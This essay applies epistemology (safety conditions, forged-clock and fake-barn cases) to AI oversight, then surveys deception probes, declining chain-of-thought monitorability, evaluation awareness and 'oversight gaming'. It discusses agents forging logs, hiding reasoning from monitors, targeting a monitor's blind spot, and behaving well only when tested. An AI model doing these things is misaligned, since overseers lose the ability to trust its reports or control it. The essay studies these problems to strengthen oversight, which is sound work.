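One possible explanation is that the demon is an exception in Russell's life. If Russell has relied on his clock for years and the demon is there for only one morning, the clock's readings over those years still depend closely on the time. An agent might be similar if it would have forged its log only on this one night, perhaps because of an unusual instruction in the task. If it hides only one violation in a hundred, a clean log can be up to 100 times as likely after a run without a violation as after a run with one. But if the agent's readiness to forge comes from its training,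 it will probably be present every night, and the overseer can't appeal to a better record from other nights.

Kelp also gives a second version of the case to avoid the comparison with a stopped clock. This time the demon wants Mary to believe that it is 8:20 or later. If she comes down before 8:20, he will set the clock to 8:20, and otherwise he will leave it alone. She comes down at 8:20. If she had come down at 8:25, the clock would have shown 8:25, so it doesn't behave like a stopped clock. Similarly, an agent could hide any contact with outside servers but leave contact with the company's other machines in the log. A clean log would then at least be evidence that the agent had not contacted the company's other machines.

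Faria replies that the clock was effectively stopped until 8:20, and that Mary could easily have come down a minute early. He compares her to a driver who has passed only barn façades and is now looking at the first real barn, with only real barns ahead. He thinks the driver doesn't know it is a barn, and that Mary likewise doesn't know the time.

To avoid relying only on intuitions about such cases, he adopts a definition of risk from Pritchard. A belief is at risk if it is false in at least half of the nearby worlds where the person holds it on the same basis. Suppose Mary could just as easily have come down at any minute from 8:15 to 8:25. With the original demon, she would in all eleven cases have believed it was 8:20, and she would have been wrong in ten of them. With the revised demon, she would have believed it in six cases and been wrong in five. Her belief is therefore at risk in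 both versions.

The same definition gives a different result for the log. Suppose the agent would have broken the rule and hidden it in 20% of the nearby ways the night could have gone. The overseer would have believed the run was clean in every case, and been wrong in 20% of them. By this definition her belief is not at risk, even though her log, like a stopped clock, would have read the same whatever happened. The result differs because a belief about the time can be wrong in many ways, while a run is either clean or not, and most runs are clean. The belief of someone who trusts a log picked at random from a folder where 30% are forgeries would not be at risk either. Faria admits that the required proportion is vague, but for oversight it would have to be much lower than half.

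### Which method is the overseer using?

Grundmann tries to show that Russell's belief is safe after all by counting some external conditions as part of the method by which a person forms a belief. As Mortini explains the proposal, Russell's method is reading a clock that works properly. If the demon had interfered, Russell would have been using a different method, reading a faulty clock, so his error in that case doesn't count against the safety of his actual belief. On the same account, the overseer's method is reading a log that the agent has left alone. She could not easily have gone wrong by that method, so her belief is safe and she can know.

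Mortini objects that this also makes Henry's belief safe. Williamson's very detailed descriptions of methods had the same problem. In one of Mortini's examples, your flatmate plans to eat a bowl of grapes and replace them with fakes, but you reach the kitchen first and see the real ones. To make your belief safe in the same way, we would have to define your method as seeing real grapes. We would then have no obvious reason to define Henry's as merely seeing something that looks like a barn.

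Grundmann accepts that we cannot define a method however we like. He considers a clock that works for one minute a day and is wildly inaccurate the rest of the time. Someone who happens to look during that minute does not learn the time, because she means to rely on a clock that works all day. In his view, what counts as a person's method depends on what normally causes the person's beliefs, what a faculty is for, and what the person intends.

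The would-be forger's log is somewhat like that clock. The overseer intends to rely on a log that records connections whether or not the agent has something to hide, but her log records them only when the agent has behaved. If what she intends to rely on determines which method she is using, she does not know that the run was clean.

Grundmann could reply that an untouched log is what normally causes the overseer's beliefs, provided the agent has behaved well for a long time. The overseer's method would then be reading an untouched log, just as the method in Russell's clock case is reading a working clock. But it follows that two overseers with identical logs of identical runs could differ in what they know, because one agent misbehaved last year and the other didn't. That may be acceptable, since people's past experience with an instrument often matters. The reply is less helpful in practice,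 because the overseer's information about last year comes from the same log.

### Does it matter whether any forgery exists?

Mortini prefers to leave Russell's method alone and describe his surroundings more carefully. Henry's district actually contains façades, whereas Russell's clock works and the demon only might have interfered with it. Russell would be in Henry's position if he had come down to a room full of stopped clocks and happened to look at the only working one. Mortini agrees that environmental luck would be a problem there, but he thinks the actual Russell is more like a driver he calls Barney*. Barney* reaches a fork where the right turn leads to a district full of façades, but he happens to turn left into an ordinary district and sees a barn. He is lucky to be in a place where he can trust his eyes. Given that he is there, it isn't luck that his belief is true, and Mortini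 holds that he knows it is a barn.

He therefore adds a clause to the safety condition. On his environment-relative version, a belief is safe if it is true in most or all of the close worlds where the person forms it by the same method *and* in the same environment. If we hold Henry's environment fixed, the façades remain, and he could easily have taken one for a barn. With Russell's fixed, the demon does not interfere, and Russell reads the time correctly whenever he comes down.

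On this account the overseer's belief is safe. The possibilities in which her agent tampers with the log belong to a different environment, so they don't count. In the possibilities where the agent breaks the rule without tampering, the log shows the violation, and she does not believe that the run was clean. The overseer whose folder contains 300 actual forgeries does not have a safe belief, because the forgeries are part of her environment, just as the façades are part of Henry's.

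These two verdicts are odd together. The genuine log in the folder may come from an agent that could never have altered it, yet its reader lacks knowledge because of what other agents did. The would-be forger's log gives its reader knowledge, even though that reader would have missed any violation. If both overseers learned all the facts about their agents, the one reading the genuine log in the folder would have much better reason than the other overseer to keep trusting the agent's logs.

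It is also unclear what belongs to an environment. The demon has not interfered, but he is there and prepared to act. If we count his readiness as part of Russell's environment and hold it fixed, he interferes in every world where Russell comes down at another time, and Russell's belief is unsafe again. Similarly, we can describe the overseer's environment as one where the agent leaves the log alone or as one where the agent would rewrite the log after a violation. Both descriptions are true of that night, but they lead to opposite verdicts.

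Mortini acknowledges he has no precise account of environments. If Henry's environment included his exact position, he would be looking at the real barn in every close world, and his belief would be safe. If an environment were just a region of space, a driver one metre outside fake-barn country would count as being in a friendly environment, even though he could easily have crossed the border. Mortini considers treating the idea of an environment as basic, or using our judgements about who knows to set an environment's boundaries, and he is not fully satisfied with either. If we take the second option, we have to decide whether the overseer knows before we can say what her environment is.

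### Danger that has passed

Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, argues that Russell's belief was safe all along. He compares Russell to someone who puts on a gas mask just as poison gas comes under the door. That person was in great danger a moment ago but can now breathe safely. Similarly, Russell was in danger of forming a false belief while he lay in bed and had not decided when to get up. Once he had decided to come down at 8:22, the demon was not going to interfere. Bogardus thinks Kelp has confused a risk just before Russell formed his belief with a risk in the way he formed it.

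He also warns against relying on a general sense of which possible worlds are similar to ours. Instead, we should ask whether a person who believed the instrument's reading would be right, given the situation as it stands. Suppose the agent finished work at six, leaving a clean and accurate log, and the overseer reads it at nine. If she believed the log, she would be right. On this reasoning, any danger had passed before she read it, so her belief is safe and counts as knowledge.

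This conflicts with the usual verdict that Sally doesn't know the shoes are red. The danger to her belief had also passed, because the showroom's owner had made his choice before she arrived.

Logs make the issue especially difficult because whatever makes a log true or false has already happened by the time someone reads it. If we hold those past events fixed, every true belief about last night's run is safe, including one that the overseer got from a crashed recorder. Bogardus sees the general problem and says we must ask what a method *would* produce, not what it did produce on this occasion. But this doesn't tell us whether to hold the agent's good behaviour fixed or treat it as something that could easily have been different. Grundmann thinks we should not hold Russell's decision to come down at 8:22 fixed, because it is not part of his method of telling the time. By the same reasoning,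 we should not hold the agent's good behaviour fixed, because it is not part of how the overseer reads a log.

Baumann (2008), in *Is Knowledge Safe?*, had already raised this difficulty. Suppose a world counts as close only if it shares our world's initial conditions. He asks whether these are the conditions one second or ten minutes before someone begins to form a belief, and finds too many possible answers. The overseer could easily be wrong if we start from midnight, when the agent has yet to choose, but not if we start from nine in the morning, when the run is over.

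Baumann's own counterexample to safety involves two bank robbers, Gottit and Nogood, who each wear a perfect mask of the other. Gottit's mask slips just once in his career, and a passer-by called Frank sees that the robber is Gottit. Baumann thinks Frank plainly knows this, though he could easily have believed the same thing falsely on a day when Nogood was wearing his Gottit mask. An overseer could be in Frank's position if two agents each recorded their violations under the other's name, but on one occasion a violation was logged under the name of the agent that committed it. She would be right about which agent broke the rule, but she could easily have blamed the same agent for something the other had done. The question of whether an overseer knows what she correctly believes can therefore arise for alerts as well as all-clears.

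### A clock that could stop at any moment

Bogardus rejects Kelp's example but agrees that people can have unsafe knowledge. He offers a case in which the danger has not passed. The world's most accurate clock hangs in Smith's office. It keeps time with a sensor that a decaying radioactive isotope would disrupt. Although it was very unlikely to happen, someone has left such an isotope nearby. It could decay at any moment, and when it does, the clock will freeze at 8:22. Smith always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25 and looks at the clock. Today she arrives at 8:22, before the isotope has decayed, and correctly believes that it is 8:22.

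Bogardus thinks Smith obviously knows the time, because she has read an excellent clock that is working normally. But the isotope could easily have decayed already, in which case she might have arrived at 8:21 or 8:24 and believed that it was 8:22. He compares her clock to a sturdy bridge with Godzilla rampaging nearby. Crossing the bridge is unsafe, but it is still sturdy and will take people across until Godzilla reaches it. In his view, a threat that has not yet struck makes a belief unsafe without preventing knowledge.

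One objection is that Smith's belief is safe, but only by luck, so it is not safely safe. Similarly, a person who got across a bridge might say that, against the odds, she had crossed safely. Bogardus replies that nobody would call a chair safe if the same isotope could set off a bomb underneath it, even if the bomb had not gone off. He adds that the worlds nearest to Smith's have the same clock and isotope, so if her belief is safe in her own world, it must also be safe in those worlds, which would make it safely safe.

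Defenders of safety have also responded by reexamining the method Smith used. Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Is Safety in Danger?*, argues that Smith's belief is safe if external facts help determine which method she used. Grundmann sees no important difference between Smith's clock and Russell's, but thinks Broncano-Berrocal's way of defining methods has severe problems.

In AI oversight, the counterpart of Smith's clock is a log that the overseer reads while the agent is still working. The recorder is excellent, and so far the agent has contacted only the permitted servers. At any moment it might contact another server and freeze the log so that it still shows only permitted connections. The overseer reads the log at nine o'clock, before this has happened, and correctly believes that the agent has made no unauthorised connections so far. If Smith knows the time, the overseer seems to have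 knowledge too.

However, the isotope's decay has nothing to do with the time, whereas the agent would freeze the log because there was something to record. In Bogardus's comparison, Smith's clock is a strong bridge with a monster nearby. The log is more like a bridge that would collapse under a heavy load, a weakness it has before any load arrives. The agent's write access likewise makes the log vulnerable now, so someone who agrees that Smith knows the time can still deny that the overseer knows what her agent has done.

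Zhao (2025), in *Safety and Future Dependence*, thinks that arguments about such examples usually end in stalemate because defenders of safety simply deny that the person knows. He offers a case in which this denial has a consequence he finds implausible. A well-informed citizen believes that Lincoln is President and has not heard about the shooting at the theatre. One millisecond before Lincoln dies, this belief is still true, but it is unsafe because he could easily have died a millisecond sooner. Timothy Williamson accepts that the citizen's belief may be unsafe if Lincoln is about to be assassinated. But if Lincoln had died a little later, the belief would have been further from error at that same moment and could have been safe. Zhao concludes that defenders who deny that the citizen knows must accept that whether someone knows something now can depend on what happens afterwards.

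His argument, applied to the live log, would make the overseer's knowledge at nine o'clock depend on whether the agent broke the rule a moment later. A defender of the safety condition can reasonably reply that if the agent is ready at nine to break the rule and freeze the log, that readiness already makes the overseer's belief unsafe, because the belief could easily be false, whatever the agent goes on to do. This reply is harder to give when nothing about the agent at nine makes its later misconduct likely.

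### An informant who is honest with some people

The last of these cases is about testimony, so it suits a model's self-reports better than its logs. Bogardus quotes it from *Unsafe Knowledge* (Comesaña, 2005). Andy is holding a Halloween party at a house that is hard to find, so he has hired Judy to stand at a crossroads and tell guests that the party is down the left road. He doesn't want Michael to come, so if Judy sees Michael, she is to give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. A guest seriously considers dressing up as Michael but decides against it at the last moment. Judy correctly tells him that the party is down the left road.

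Comesaña holds that the guest knows where the party is, although he could easily have believed the same thing on the same basis and been wrong. In his view, knowledge requires only that Judy be reliable. She is, but she is not reliably reliable, because her reliability depended on the guest not wearing a costume that he nearly wore. Bogardus replies that the guest was safe from the moment he decided against the costume. In the later *Safety and epistemic Frankfurt cases*, Comesaña (2013) suggests that cases of this kind led Sosa to abandon the safety condition.

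A model could be like Judy if it told the truth only to some of its overseers. Suppose it answers its engineers honestly but would tell the security team that all was well whatever it had done. One overseer belongs to both teams. She nearly logs in with her security account, but uses her engineering account instead and asks whether the model contacted any other servers. It truthfully says it did not.

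The overseer has a stronger claim to knowledge than the reader of the would-be forger's log. Because she was asking as an engineer, the model would have told her if it had contacted another server. Her evidence therefore depends on what the model did, and the likelihood ratio of its answer may be very high. It would also have taken more to mislead her than to mislead the guest. His costume alone would have made Judy's directions false, but if the overseer had asked from her security account, the model's answer would have misled her only if it had also broken the rule. A closer parallel to Judy would be a model that tells everyone where it keeps its records and then moves them whenever the security team asks.

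Kelp doubts that the guest's possible error is close enough to matter, because Judy would have to mistake him for Michael and phone Andy, and Andy would have to move the whole party. Grundmann replies that we should not measure closeness by counting the facts that would be different. If Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, many things would have changed, but all as a result of one small act. Likewise, the guest's costume would have set off all the other changes. An agent might need a hundred steps to forge a convincing log, but the forgery is still a nearby possibility if one decision that the agent could easily have made would have started them all.

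### Three accurate logs

Three cases can be used to compare the accounts. In each, the log is accurate and untouched when the overseer reads it, but the agent would have hidden any violation. In the first, misconduct was unlikely, because the agent would have broken a rule only if a great deal had been different. In the second, the agent nearly contacted a forbidden server during the night, but decided against it and finished work before the overseer read the log. In the third, the agent is still working and could break the rule and freeze the log at any moment. The verdicts come from applying each account to AI, and the philosophers have not made these claims themselves.

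| Account | Misconduct unlikely | Misconduct nearly chosen | Standing readiness to tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelp | She knows | She knows | She probably knows |
| Pritchard | She probably knows, since her belief is safe | She does not know | She does not know |
| Grundmann | She knows, if her method is reading an untouched log | She knows, on the same condition | She knows, on the same condition |
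| Mortini | She knows | She knows, unless the agent's readiness is part of her environment | Unclear, because the agent's readiness may be part of her environment |
| Bogardus | She knows, and her belief is safe | She knows, and her belief is safe because the danger has passed | Her belief is unsafe, but she may still know |
| Faria | Her belief is not at risk, but the log is as good as stopped | She does not know if the log is as good as stopped; her belief is at risk only if error was at least as likely as not | The same as when misconduct was nearly chosen |

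## Does distribution shift undermine knowledge in the same way as forgery?

Suppose a medical AI model can tell Covid patients from healthy people very accurately, but also diagnoses Covid in people who have SARS, a related disease. The flaw hardly matters in a hospital that almost never sees SARS. In an example from Vandenburgh, a hospital where SARS is fairly common starts using the model. The model misdiagnoses many patients there, and Vandenburgh argues that even its correct Covid diagnoses are unsafe, because a patient with Covid could easily have had SARS instead and the model would have given the same diagnosis.

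Suppose each hospital treats 100 Covid patients and the model correctly diagnoses them all. The first hospital also treats one SARS patient, so 1 of its 101 Covid diagnoses is wrong, or about 1%. The second also treats 100 SARS patients, so 100 of its 200 Covid diagnoses are wrong. Although nobody has altered the model or its inputs, a doctor who reads a correct diagnosis in the second hospital is in much the same position as the overseer who opened a genuine log in a folder with 300 forgeries.

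Vandenburgh describes Henry's district in the same terms. Henry's eyesight is reliable on ordinary roads, but the façades have changed the mix of barn-like objects he sees. Vandenburgh also counts deliberate attacks as a kind of distribution shift, because attackers change the mix of inputs a system receives. If this is right, a forger's intentions matter only insofar as they affect how easily an error could occur.

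### More misconduct, or a weaker link

An overseer's clean readings can become less trustworthy because misconduct becomes more common or because her monitor catches less of it. In the original example of 10,000 runs, 100 were bad and the log caught 95 of them, so 5 of the 9,905 clean readings were false.

Suppose the company gives the agent a harder job, and the number of bad runs rises to 3,000. The log still catches 95% of them, so it misses 150. Adding the 7,000 good runs gives 7,150 clean readings, of which 2.1% are false. Now suppose the agent keeps its old job, with 100 bad runs, but the network gets busier and the recorder starts to lose entries. If the log then catches only half of the bad runs, 50 of the 9,950 clean readings are false, or 0.5%.

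| | Bad runs | Detection rate | False clean readings | Share false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original job and recorder | 100 | 95% | 5 of 9,905 | 0.05% | 20 |
| Harder job | 3,000 | 95% | 150 of 7,150 | 2.1% | 20 |
| Failing recorder | 100 | 50% | 50 of 9,950 | 0.5% | 2 |
| Harder job and failing recorder | 3,000 | 50% | 1,500 of 8,500 | 17.6% | 2 |

A clean reading is about four times as likely to be false with the harder job as with the failing recorder. But the log is still very useful there. Without it, an overseer who assumed every run was clean would be wrong 30% of the time, and the log reduces this to 2.1%. The failing recorder only reduces her errors from 1% to 0.5%. In that case, as when the monitor had crashed, she is usually right because the agent usually behaves.

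The failing recorder also gives her less evidence than a log that an agent sometimes forges. When the agent forged the log in 20 of its 100 bad runs, a clean reading still had a likelihood ratio of about 4.2. An accidental fault can therefore weaken the evidence more than a moderate amount of forgery does.

The SARS example is harder to classify. The model responds to each disease in the same way at both hospitals, so only the patients seem to have changed. But at the second hospital it misdiagnoses a larger share of the people without Covid, because more of them have SARS, the one disease it confuses with Covid. This weakens the overall link between its diagnosis and Covid.

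The same thing can happen to a log. Suppose, as before, that it always records a forbidden connection and never records a deleted file. Its detection rate is 95% when 95 of the 100 bad runs involve connections. If a new task makes deletions more tempting, so that they account for half of the bad runs, the rate falls to 50%, even though an engineer who inspects the recorder will find nothing wrong with it.

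Vandenburgh thinks that before people can learn from a model, it has to withstand the shifts they can expect where they use it, but not every possible shift. A hospital can find out how common SARS is among its patients, but an overseer will find it harder to learn which kinds of misconduct a new task makes more likely, since she would normally learn this from the monitor whose detection rate is in question.

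### Can a probe work in settings where nobody has tested it?

Activation probes seem to avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what a model writes. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra, that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond reading its chain of thought. It lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

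A probe trained on labelled examples of honesty and deception will work in a new setting only if the model's honest and deceptive activations differ in the same way there. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare this with police interrogation, which works, to the extent that it does, because people tend to be stressed when they lie, although a person can lie without stress.

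A language model might have an internal feature that is active whenever it deceives someone, and a probe could rely on that feature. But a regular pattern of behaviour doesn't always have a single internal cause. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack. An opponent may notice the habit and plan for it, but the program may contain nothing that represents discovered attacks, because each one results from a separate search for a good move.

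Researchers could settle the question by testing the probe on many kinds of deception. Smith and colleagues argue that this isn't yet possible for the most important kind, strategic deception, which they define as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone in order to achieve some outcome. They argue that there aren't enough examples that can be confidently labeled as strategic deception or as honesty to measure how well a probe detects it.

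Wrong labels could make a useless probe look better than a useful one. Suppose a test contains 100 examples labelled as deceptive, but in 80 of them the model is only role-playing. A probe that detects only role-play would score 80%, while one that detects strategic deception perfectly and ignores role-play would score 20%. A company that chose its probe by this test would pick the wrong one, and an overseer could not learn from either score what detection rate to use for her 10,000 runs.

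### Strategy or reflex?

The labels are uncertain partly because behaviour can mislead others without any plan to mislead them. A stick insect deceives predators, but it can't do otherwise. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then run out to play. Perhaps it intends to fool its owner, or it has only learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player who bluffs clearly does more, because he acts on a belief about what his opponent will think.

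If the dog keeps whining in the same way when its owner is obviously sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way by changing what it has reason to think about its audience, but this takes much more work than labelling a transcript.

Smith and colleagues apply this to a model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to favour those applicants without triggering the monitor. It may have planned to conceal this, or picked up a habit of writing that happened to earn reward. If it was a habit, the model spoofed its monitor without scheming, and a probe for strategic deception should not flag it.

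### Lying or playing a part?

Researchers have often found it hard to make a helpful model deceive anyone, so many of their tests put the model in a fictional situation. One prompt in MASK, a test of how readily models lie, casts the model as a secret service agent who guards documents beneath the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach, and the agent has a reason to cover one up. When Smith and colleagues gave this prompt to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it assured the President that everything was secure, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and gaze.

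MASK would label this reply as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, any more than an actor is when he speaks his lines. They asked four Google models how likely such prompts were in ordinary use, and three rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less plausible than prompts from real users. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of the person who wrote the prompts, it very often suggested an AI safety researcher. But these questions may have drawn attention to how artificial the prompts were, so they don't show how a model interprets a prompt when nobody asks.

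A wrong answer can also be a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. In an early version of another test, the model had to answer hazardous science questions with a single letter and was told that a correct answer would help the user build a weapon. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan, so it probably wasn't trying to make him believe the answer, even though the wrong letter alone looked like deception.

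### Lying, or believing something else?

Deception also requires the model to believe something other than what it says, and a prompt can change what it believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. If it then called itself Qwen, a researcher might record this as a lie, since it normally calls itself Gemini. However, it was very difficult to make Gemini give up the claim, whereas telling models to stop role-playing almost always worked after the MASK prompts. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, so its answer was honest but mistaken.

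This is difficult to check because people usually work out what someone believes from what she does and what she wants. If a hungry animal ignores a bowl, it probably doesn't believe the bowl contains food. Researchers are much less sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In a plain conversation, its only actions are further statements, which may be part of the same lie.

### Ways around the labelling problem

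Smith and colleagues consider several ways of getting better labels. One is to ask only whether a model says something it believes to be false, and ignore its intentions. Such statements are much easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers would still have to know what the model believed and decide whether a line of fiction counts as false.

Researchers could also label an example as deceptive if the model states its intention in its chain of thought. Such a statement is usually convincing evidence. But this method labels all unspoken deception as honest, so it can't show whether a probe detects deception that a reader of the chain of thought would miss. Smith and colleagues note that the most sophisticated deception known in 2025 still depended on written reasoning, and they expected this might change as models became more capable.

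Another method is to give a model a false belief and then train it to lie about that belief. Researchers first train the model on many documents that present a false claim as true. This sometimes works, but it is less dependable for implausible claims, and researchers have to check whether the model holds the belief by questioning it, as they would any other model. If they then train it to hide the belief, they lose much of their evidence that it has one.

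Researchers might avoid artificial tests and look for deception in ordinary work, where a model's actions can contradict its words. Smith and colleagues warned that natural examples have even more possible explanations, and that the models of 2025 might not deceive anyone strategically in such settings. The transcripts from the 2026 hacking of Hugging Face contain real cases of agents producing false outputs on purpose. But the investigators inferred the agents' motives from their chains of thought, so labels based on these cases have the same weakness as any others taken from written reasoning.

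Finally, a probe trained on simple lies might also work on complicated ones. Smith and colleagues don't deny this, but they object that nobody could tell whether it had worked, and that a company would want evidence that the probe worked before delaying a model's release because of it. Their argument therefore leaves open whether a probe reading depends on deception in the right way. If it does, an overseer who relies on it might have knowledge by some philosophers' standards, even though no test has yet shown that the probe is reliable.

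### A new model can defeat an old monitor

A monitor tested on one model may work less well on the next, even if engineers change neither the monitor nor the tasks. TNW (2026) reports that around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere published a paper in July 2025 that called chain-of-thought monitorability a new and fragile opportunity. A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) that language models tend to reason in ordinary language because they learned from human text. But the team was preparing for a time when it could no longer monitor models this way.

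The clearest evidence of a decline comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. Even when nobody encouraged Astra to evade its monitors, its chain of thought was less informative at most lengths than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when both models' chains of thought were long, but it did not always disappear. In one set of health questions, the patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, yet its written reasoning seemed independent of that opinion.

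OpenAI also measured controllability, which is a model's ability to follow instructions about what its chain of thought should look like, such as writing only in lower-case letters. Longer chains of thought are harder to control, so OpenAI compared ones of similar length. Among those of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. In one case, OpenAI told the models not to think about the question. Astra described a quiet room and still gave the correct answer, so a reader couldn't tell from its chain of thought how it had reached that answer.

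Davies and Bearman point out that a model can have this ability without using it to mislead anyone. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a hard task inside ordinary, unrelated text. This suggests Astra can evade a chain-of-thought monitor only on tasks it can do without written reasoning. But OpenAI reports that Astra can do many more such tasks than earlier models could, and says it would soon have much less confidence in its monitoring if the trend continued.

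The other companies reported smaller changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models the company has tested at controlling their written reasoning and completing covert tasks undetected. Anthropic calls this "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". In the same document, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, but attributed the increase to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. According to Davies and Bearman, Mythos 5.1 was only slightly more controllable than Mythos Preview, an earlier model, and only with the most effective prompt.

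Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, but after allowing for length, it found no increase in controllability over Gemini 3.1 Pro. So a model can become harder to monitor without gaining more control over its chain of thought. Each of these comparisons is between models from the same company, and the companies use different tests, so the results don't show which company's model is now the hardest to monitor.

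A change of model also makes a monitor's counts ambiguous. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 past internal coding tasks in a simulation, and used its monitor to look for misconduct. The monitor flagged serious misconduct 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or the monitor may have missed a larger share of its misconduct. If the two models had misbehaved equally often and all the flags were correct, the monitor's detection rate for Astra would be about 47% of its rate for Sol.

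OpenAI thinks Astra is better aligned, and some of its evidence doesn't depend on reading a chain of thought. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra and Sol a simulated research task and counted how often they falsified data labels. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. A difference that large is hard to attribute to a weaker monitor. But Apollo also found that Astra often detected that it was being tested.

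### When the model recognises the test

Researchers test a model to learn how it will behave in ordinary use, so any difference between the test and ordinary use is a distribution shift. Normally this only makes the test less informative than they hoped, but a model that notices the difference can also act on it. Smith and colleagues cite 2025 work by Schoen and colleagues showing that modern training methods had not reduced the rate of scheming to zero. A lower rate after training could mean that a model schemes less, or that it has become better at recognising when someone is looking for scheming.

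Such suspicions appear more often in the reasoning of newer models. In OpenAI's simulation of past coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original, real conversations. In Apollo's tests, the figure was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same level of reasoning effort, and 50.6% for Astra at its highest level. These figures include only written suspicions. Since Astra's chains of thought tend to be shorter and less informative, the figures may understate how often it recognised a test.

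Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in ordinary use. If it recognises half of its tests and misbehaves in 1% of all tests, it would misbehave in 2% of ordinary runs. If it recognises 99% of its tests, the same 1% result is compatible with misconduct in every ordinary run. Researchers can correct for this awareness only if they know how often the model recognises tests, and the rate at which it writes that it suspects a test is only a lower limit.

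OpenAI tried to deal with this by looking only at tasks in which neither model had shown signs of awareness. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misconduct than Sol. This is good evidence if models usually write down their suspicions, but much weaker evidence if they often don't. Apollo was more cautious about its own results, concluding that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because the model was so often aware of the tests and Apollo had only three days to run them.

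Awareness that it may be in a simulation can make a model look worse as well as better. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation.

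If Astra attacks outside targets only when it correctly concludes that they are simulated, these runs overstate the danger. But in real incidents, models from other developers wrongly said that parts of their environment were simulated and then took unauthorised actions. A model that made this mistake could unintentionally do real damage.

A test that a model recognises as a test falls between an accidental shift and forgery. Tests usually differ from ordinary use by accident, because researchers find it hard to imitate a real workplace. But if a model behaves well in tests so that a company will release it, it is using that difference to deceive its overseers. OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" when a model acts on its reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it, in a way that undermines what the result should mean. A model might do this out of habit, without any hidden goal,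 but its clean test record would leave an overseer just as badly informed about how it behaves in ordinary use.

### What intent changes

A clean log has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of no violation whether the recorder accidentally loses half of all violations or the agent hides half of them from a perfect recorder. An overseer who has read one clean log is therefore no better off in the first case than in the second, at least if bad runs are equally common in both.

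Distribution shift and forgery are likely to develop differently, though. Suppose an agent can commit five kinds of violation, and a monitor always catches four of them but never the fifth. If all five are equally common, the monitor's detection rate is 80%. A new task might happen to raise the fifth kind's share from 20% to 40%, which would reduce the detection rate to 60%. An agent that knows which kind the monitor misses, and wants to avoid detection, will commit only that kind. The detection rate then falls to zero, while the engineers' tests, which include all five kinds equally, still give 80%.

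An accidental shift can also hit a monitor's weakest point. The Covid model was moved, by chance, to a hospital full of patients with the one disease it couldn't recognise. Most other hospitals would have exposed the flaw less, so the model's average performance is still a reasonable guide to how it will do in the next one. But when an agent is looking for gaps in a monitor, the monitor's performance on the violation it handles worst is a better guide than its average.

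Repairs also last longer when nobody is working against them. If engineers retrain the Covid model on SARS patients, SARS will not change to look more like Covid, but if they teach a monitor to catch the fifth kind of violation, an agent that wants to avoid detection may look for a sixth. Engineers can measure an accidental fault by planting violations under the new conditions, because the recorder will lose planted entries as readily as real ones. But an agent that can tell which violations they planted may leave those in the log and remove its own.

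## Can an overseer know that the signals are not being spoofed?

An overseer who has learned that agents can rewrite logs may try to dismiss the worry by argument. She reasons that she knows last night's log is accurate, and that an accurate log is not a falsified one, so she knows that nobody has falsified it. Each step seems reasonable, but it is suspicious that she could rule out a forgery without checking the recorder.

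"Falsified" has to mean altered so that the log is inaccurate. An agent can also forge a log that turns out to be accurate, so even if the argument succeeded, it wouldn't show that nobody had tampered with the log.

The argument relies on closure, the principle that sensitivity conflicts with. Alspector-Kelly's *Epistemic Closure* says roughly that if someone knows P, and believes Q because P implies it, then she knows Q. This is hard to deny, since she can see that Q must be true if P is. But the principle also works in reverse. If the overseer doesn't know that nobody falsified the log, then she doesn't know the log is accurate. Closure alone doesn't settle which way she should reason.

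It matters how the overseer came to think the log was accurate. She concluded from the log that the agent had made no unauthorised connections, then took the log's agreement with that conclusion as evidence that the log was accurate.

### Zebras and disguised mules

Fred Dretske gave a famous example against closure in 1970. A visitor to a zoo looks into the zebra paddock, sees a zebra, and knows that it is one. If it is a zebra, it isn't a mule disguised to look exactly like a zebra. Dretske thought the visitor doesn't know that it isn't a disguised mule, since such a mule would have looked the same and the visitor hasn't washed the animal or tested its DNA. Dretske and Nozick both concluded that closure fails.

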